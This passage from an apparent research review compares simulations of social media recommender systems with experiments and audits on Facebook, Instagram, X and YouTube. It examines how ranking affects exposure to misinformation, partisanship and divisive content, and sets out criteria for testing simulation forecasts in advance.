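This calculation could be wrong in either direction. Bagchi and colleagues note that a surge of false claims about the election may have hidden part of the true drop. But more than a third of the experiment took place before 3 November, and the emergency changes may also have reduced how much misinformation other users passed on to the chronological group. The two teams also labelled content differently: Guess and colleagues counted all posts by sources with at least two reports against them, while Bagchi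 and colleagues used ratings of news sites. A more direct check would compare the experiment's two groups separately before and after 3 November.

Guess and colleagues replied that their main conclusions stand. According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, they agreed that readers should not apply the results to algorithms used at other times. They noted that they had warned in their original paper that a different ranking system might give different results.

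The dispute was also about what Meta had told the researchers. The company said it had been open about the emergency measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said Facebook had announced them publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much. Bagchi and colleagues point out that the researchers registered their experiment in advance but platforms don't register changes to their algorithms, so a company that knows it is being studied could change its ranking to look better.

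The same problem affects any test of a simulation. An accurate model of Facebook's normal ranking could still fail to match this experiment, because the control group's feed differed from the normal one for about seven weeks.

### Audits of X

*Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content* (Corsi, 2023) measured misinformation more directly than most audits of the platform. It used about 2.7 million tweets on COVID-19 and climate change from 14 days in January 2023, soon after Twitter began publishing each tweet's view count. Corsi compared tweets that linked to low-credibility sites with tweets that linked to high-credibility ones, and tested whether the low-credibility group got exceptional numbers of views. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* lists this audit among those that documented amplification of low-credibility content.

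That seems to conflict with the 2024 election tweets described in the previous section, where the average low-credibility tweet got only a third as many views as the average high-credibility one. Both findings can be true if they use different baselines. Suppose a conspiracy site with 1,000 followers gets 2,000 views for a tweet, and a newspaper with a million followers gets 100,000. The newspaper gets more views, but the conspiracy site gets 20 times as many per follower. Only the second comparison suggests that something other than follower count is boosting the site's views. Even then, the recommender may not be responsible, since people also find tweets through searches and reshares.

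Another audit, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* by Milli and colleagues, found that Twitter's engagement ranking amplified divisive posts that users said they did not want. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) compares which political accounts appeared in Twitter's ranked and chronological feeds in February 2023. It also summarises an audit by Ye and colleagues, who ran 120 test accounts on X during the 2024 election. The last two audits studied partisanship and the visibility of accounts. All three show that X's ranking changes what people see, but they do not measure misinformation, because a divisive or partisan post may be accurate.

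### Switching the algorithm on and off

The largest independent experiment on X also measured political effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. They worked without X's cooperation and paid participants to keep the assigned setting. In total, 4,965 people completed the study.

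Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on increased engagement and moved some opinions to the right. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who already used it. Neither change affected party loyalty or hostility towards the other party.

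The researchers also compared the first 100 posts that each setting offered. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average. Posts by news organisations appeared 58% less often, and those by political activists 27% more often. A feed with fewer news outlets and more activists might contain more false claims, but the researchers did not check.

They suggest the effect was one-way because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and people kept following them. After the experiment, people whose algorithm had been switched on had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had stayed on the chronological setting throughout. This supports simulations in which a recommender changes the network, such as the one by Tommasel and Menczer.

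It also makes chronological feeds harder to compare. A simulation usually runs each recommender from the same starting network, so its chronological platform has never had another ranking. An experiment on existing users gives a chronological feed to people who may have chosen many of their accounts under the old algorithm. The experiment therefore measures the effect of removing an algorithm, which may be much smaller than the effect of never having had it.

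Researchers can also change the order of posts without switching off the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues describe an independent experiment on X in which a browser extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down the feed. This changed how people felt about the other party, even though switching the algorithm on or off had not. The experiment concerned political anger, so it supports the idea that ranking can affect users but provides little evidence about falsehoods.

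### Do users' choices limit the effect?

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues predicted from their small model that a recommender won't lead users who choose by preference to consume more extreme content. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) tested a similar idea on YouTube itself in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*.

In one YouTube audit, automated accounts first watched the same videos as a real person, so that YouTube would treat them as that person. One account then kept watching what the person watched, while the others followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. Any difference between the first account and the others shows the effect of the person's own choices.

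On average, accounts that relied only on recommendations watched less partisan content than those that copied real people, and the difference was largest for people who watched a lot of it. When an account with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos. This agrees well with the simulation, where users whose favourite topic was the far right got less of it through the recommender than they would have chosen freely. Like the simulation, the study measured partisanship, not misinformation. It also describes YouTube after its 2019 algorithm change, so it cannot show whether earlier audits were wrong about the older version.

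*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence for misinformation, using data on all US adults active on the two platforms. The average user saw little content from sources that repeatedly published misinformation, and a small share of users saw most of it. We would expect this from the simulation if misinformation is niche content that most people avoid. But it doesn't show that users' choices concentrated the exposure, because a personalised recommender could also have done so.

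The same researchers ran an experiment that cut exposure to these sources by about 70% for several months. They found no measurable effect on any outcome they had specified in advance, even among people who had previously seen a lot of this content. Simulations that turn each exposure into a change of belief should reproduce this result. A model such as *IO Factory*, where every relevant post moves a user's opinion slightly, would probably predict some effect on the most exposed users, unless its update rate was very low. The experiment does not rule out slower effects or effects on the few people who acted on a false claim.

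In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their personal values and collected their feeds in September and October 2024. Posts from the accounts that people followed tended to match their stated values, but the posts that the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to clash with those values.

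Replies seem to be part of the reason. According to 404 Media, people mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with, but often replied to things they disagreed with. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, yet appeared to have an outsized influence on what the algorithm showed next. The pattern was stronger for Democrats, and the researchers don't know why.

The usual agent rule doesn't account for this. In most simulations, users engage with what they like, so the recommender can infer their tastes from their choices. If real users also engage with what they hate, the recommender can end up showing them more of it. A better rule would have separate probabilities for liking a post and for arguing with it.

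The study measured clashes of values, which may involve anger but not necessarily false claims. According to Stanford's (2026) summary, the better the algorithm reads people's behaviour, the further it drifts from what they care about. This observational study of one ranking system can't establish that, because it didn't compare more and less accurate versions of the algorithm.

The table shows what each study measured:

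| Study | Platform | Method | Misinformation | Anger or incivility | Partisanship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues, as summarised by Center for Social Media and Politics | Facebook, Instagram | Experiment | Yes, by source | Yes | Yes |
| Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues | Facebook, Instagram | Experiment and platform data | Yes, by source | No | No |
| Corsi | Twitter | Audit | Yes, by source | No | No |
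| Milli and colleagues | Twitter | Audit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X | Experiment | No | No | Yes |
| Epstein and colleagues | X | Observation | No | Indirectly, through clashing values | Yes |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues | YouTube | Counterfactual bots | No | No | Yes |

All three studies of misinformation labelled sources rather than individual claims, so none tested whether a recommender favours false claims over true ones from the same source.

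### One user's feed or everyone's

Even when researchers measure the same outcome in an experiment and a simulation, they are often testing different changes. An experiment changes some users' feeds and leaves the rest of the platform as it was, while a simulation usually changes everyone's feed at once.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose that each user follows 100 accounts, and that these accounts write 10 false posts a week between them. They also reshare false posts written by others. The platform has two possible feeds:

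- The ranked feed demotes some false posts and shows a user only 20% of those that arrive. But it picks the ones that this user is most likely to pass on, and the user reshares 4% of them.
- The chronological feed shows 30% of the false posts that arrive, and the user reshares 2% of them.

If everyone has the ranked feed, each user sees 10 false posts a week and reshares 0.4 of them. The 100 accounts that a user follows therefore add 40 reshares to the 10 original posts. Of the 50 false posts that arrive, the feed shows 20%, which is 10. The same calculation gives the other figures:

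| Who has the chronological feed | False posts that arrive | Seen with ranked feed | Seen with chronological feed | Average user sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody | 50 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Half of users | 33.3 | 6.7 | 10 | 8.3 |
| Almost everybody | 25 | 5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

In the top row, a small experiment comparing the two feeds shows that the chronological one increases exposure by 50%, from 10 posts to 15. A simulation that switches everyone to it shows a 25% reduction, from 10 posts to 7.5. Both results are correct, but the experiment's two groups receive posts from the same network, so comparing them leaves out the fall in the number of posts that arrive. A larger experiment would not help, because the difference between the groups is 50% in every row.

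The Facebook result is therefore compatible with a chronological feed either reducing misinformation or increasing it if everyone had that feed, since different numbers would produce a rise in both comparisons.

This is the interference between users that Pappalardo and colleagues warn about. According to Iyer, the 2020 researchers recognised that people with a chronological feed still saw posts that friends had found in their own ranked feeds. In the Twitter data used for *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, about 39% of the accounts in participants' chronological feeds were ones they did not follow, which appeared because accounts they did follow had retweeted them.

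Experiments on individual feeds also leave out the effect on creators that Clementson describes.

Researchers can make simulations and platform experiments more comparable in two ways. A modeller can simulate the experiment by switching 1% of the agents to a new feed and comparing them with the rest. If the result matches the real experiment, there is more reason to trust the same model's results when all agents are switched. Alternatively, a platform can assign entire communities or countries to one feed, so that most of a user's contacts have the same feed. This gives fewer independent units to compare, so the result is less precise.

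### A simulation of partial switches

In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) simulated changes that reached 10% to 100% of users. They used Italian Twitter data from 2018 to 2022 and divided accounts into "leaders", such as politicians and news outlets, and the users who retweeted them. For each month, the model first estimates which leaders' posts a user sees, based on how often leaders post and what similar users retweeted. It then estimates which of these posts the user retweets, based on the user's past behaviour.

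The researchers fitted the model's six parameters separately for each month. In 54 of 55 months, the model described the retweets better than repeating the previous month's pattern did. The exception was March 2020, when COVID-19 lockdowns began in Italy.

They then simulated four changes. The first two were accuracy prompts and prebunking, a form of the inoculation described earlier. For both, they took the effect on individuals from earlier studies and applied it only to untrustworthy sources. The third was a chronological feed, which showed users only the leaders they had retweeted in the previous month, in proportion to how often those leaders posted. The fourth was a new ranking that gave less weight to similar users and to frequent posting.

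| Change, applied to everyone | Retweets per user per month | Attention diversity | Segregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prebunking | −1.6 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Accuracy prompts | −0.3 | −0.0002 | Negligible |
| Chronological feed | −1.5 | +0.012 | −0.11 |
| New ranking | +3.8 | +0.001 | −0.01 |

Attention diversity is the fraction of leaders who effectively share a user's attention. Segregation measures how far leaders fall into groups with separate audiences. The chronological feed reduced segregation in every run when everyone had it, and in 86% of runs when only 10% did.

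Pisani and colleagues think experiments on individuals cannot detect these collective effects. That is true of segregation, which is a property of the whole network. But their model does not include the kind of influence in the invented example above. Each simulated month starts from the real previous month, so users with the new feed cannot change what others see later. Users also cannot start retweeting a new leader, although Gauthier and colleagues found that following new accounts was probably how X's algorithm had its lasting effect.

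The researchers point out that the fall in retweets is in the same direction as the results of experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X. This is limited support, because those results were already public and the chronological feed reduced retweets in only about two-thirds of the simulated runs. People in the model also view as many posts as before, whereas the Facebook participants spent about a fifth less time on the platform. The model may therefore predict the right direction but leave out one of the main reasons for the fall.

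These results do not show whether a chronological feed would reduce misinformation, because the researchers did not report how it changed exposure to untrustworthy sources.

### Predicting a result in advance

None of the simulations discussed in this report was used to publish a forecast of a particular platform change's effect, which researchers then measured. Some appeared before the evidence that supports them. Tommasel and Menczer's 2022 simulation, for instance, preceded Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, but it did not forecast what X's algorithm would do. When Li and colleagues compared their agents' behaviour with a field experiment on YouTube, the experiment's result was already known. A modeller who knows the right result can reach it without being dishonest, by adjusting the model until it gives that result.

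Pisani and colleagues cite evidence that language models predict the results of survey experiments about as accurately as human forecasters do, but overestimate the size of the effects. A forecast of size is therefore much more informative than a forecast of direction, which a coin toss would get right half of the time.

A convincing test would need several things:

1. The modellers publish the code, the parameters and the forecast before the experiment starts, and change nothing afterwards.
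2. They simulate the actual experiment, with the same share of users switched, the same length and the same definition of misinformation. A forecast of the untrustworthy share of a feed cannot be checked against a count of false posts.
3. They give a range for each outcome, such as a rise of 20% to 40%, and include some outcomes that they expect to stay the same.
4. They compare the forecast with simpler ones, such as "no change", the result of the last similar experiment, or the average guess of experts. A complicated model that cannot beat these adds little.
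5. The platform keeps a dated record of every change to its ranking during the experiment. Without one, nobody can tell whether the model failed or the control group changed, as it did on Facebook in 2020.
6. Researchers repeat the test on several changes, since one good forecast may be luck.

Passing such a test would support the model's account of individual users. To support its predictions for an entire platform, the model would also have to correctly forecast the results of an experiment that changes the recommender for whole communities.

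The new ranking designed by Pisani and colleagues could be a first candidate, because they have already published predictions of more retweets, slightly more varied attention and slightly less segregation. They acknowledge that only a real deployment can show whether users would respond this way. A platform would have little commercial reason to refuse, since the model predicts higher engagement. For misinformation, a better candidate is the disabled rule in X's published code that would lower the score of strangers' posts with many reposts per like. Modellers could publish their forecasts for low-credibility sources now, before X decides whether to enable the rule.
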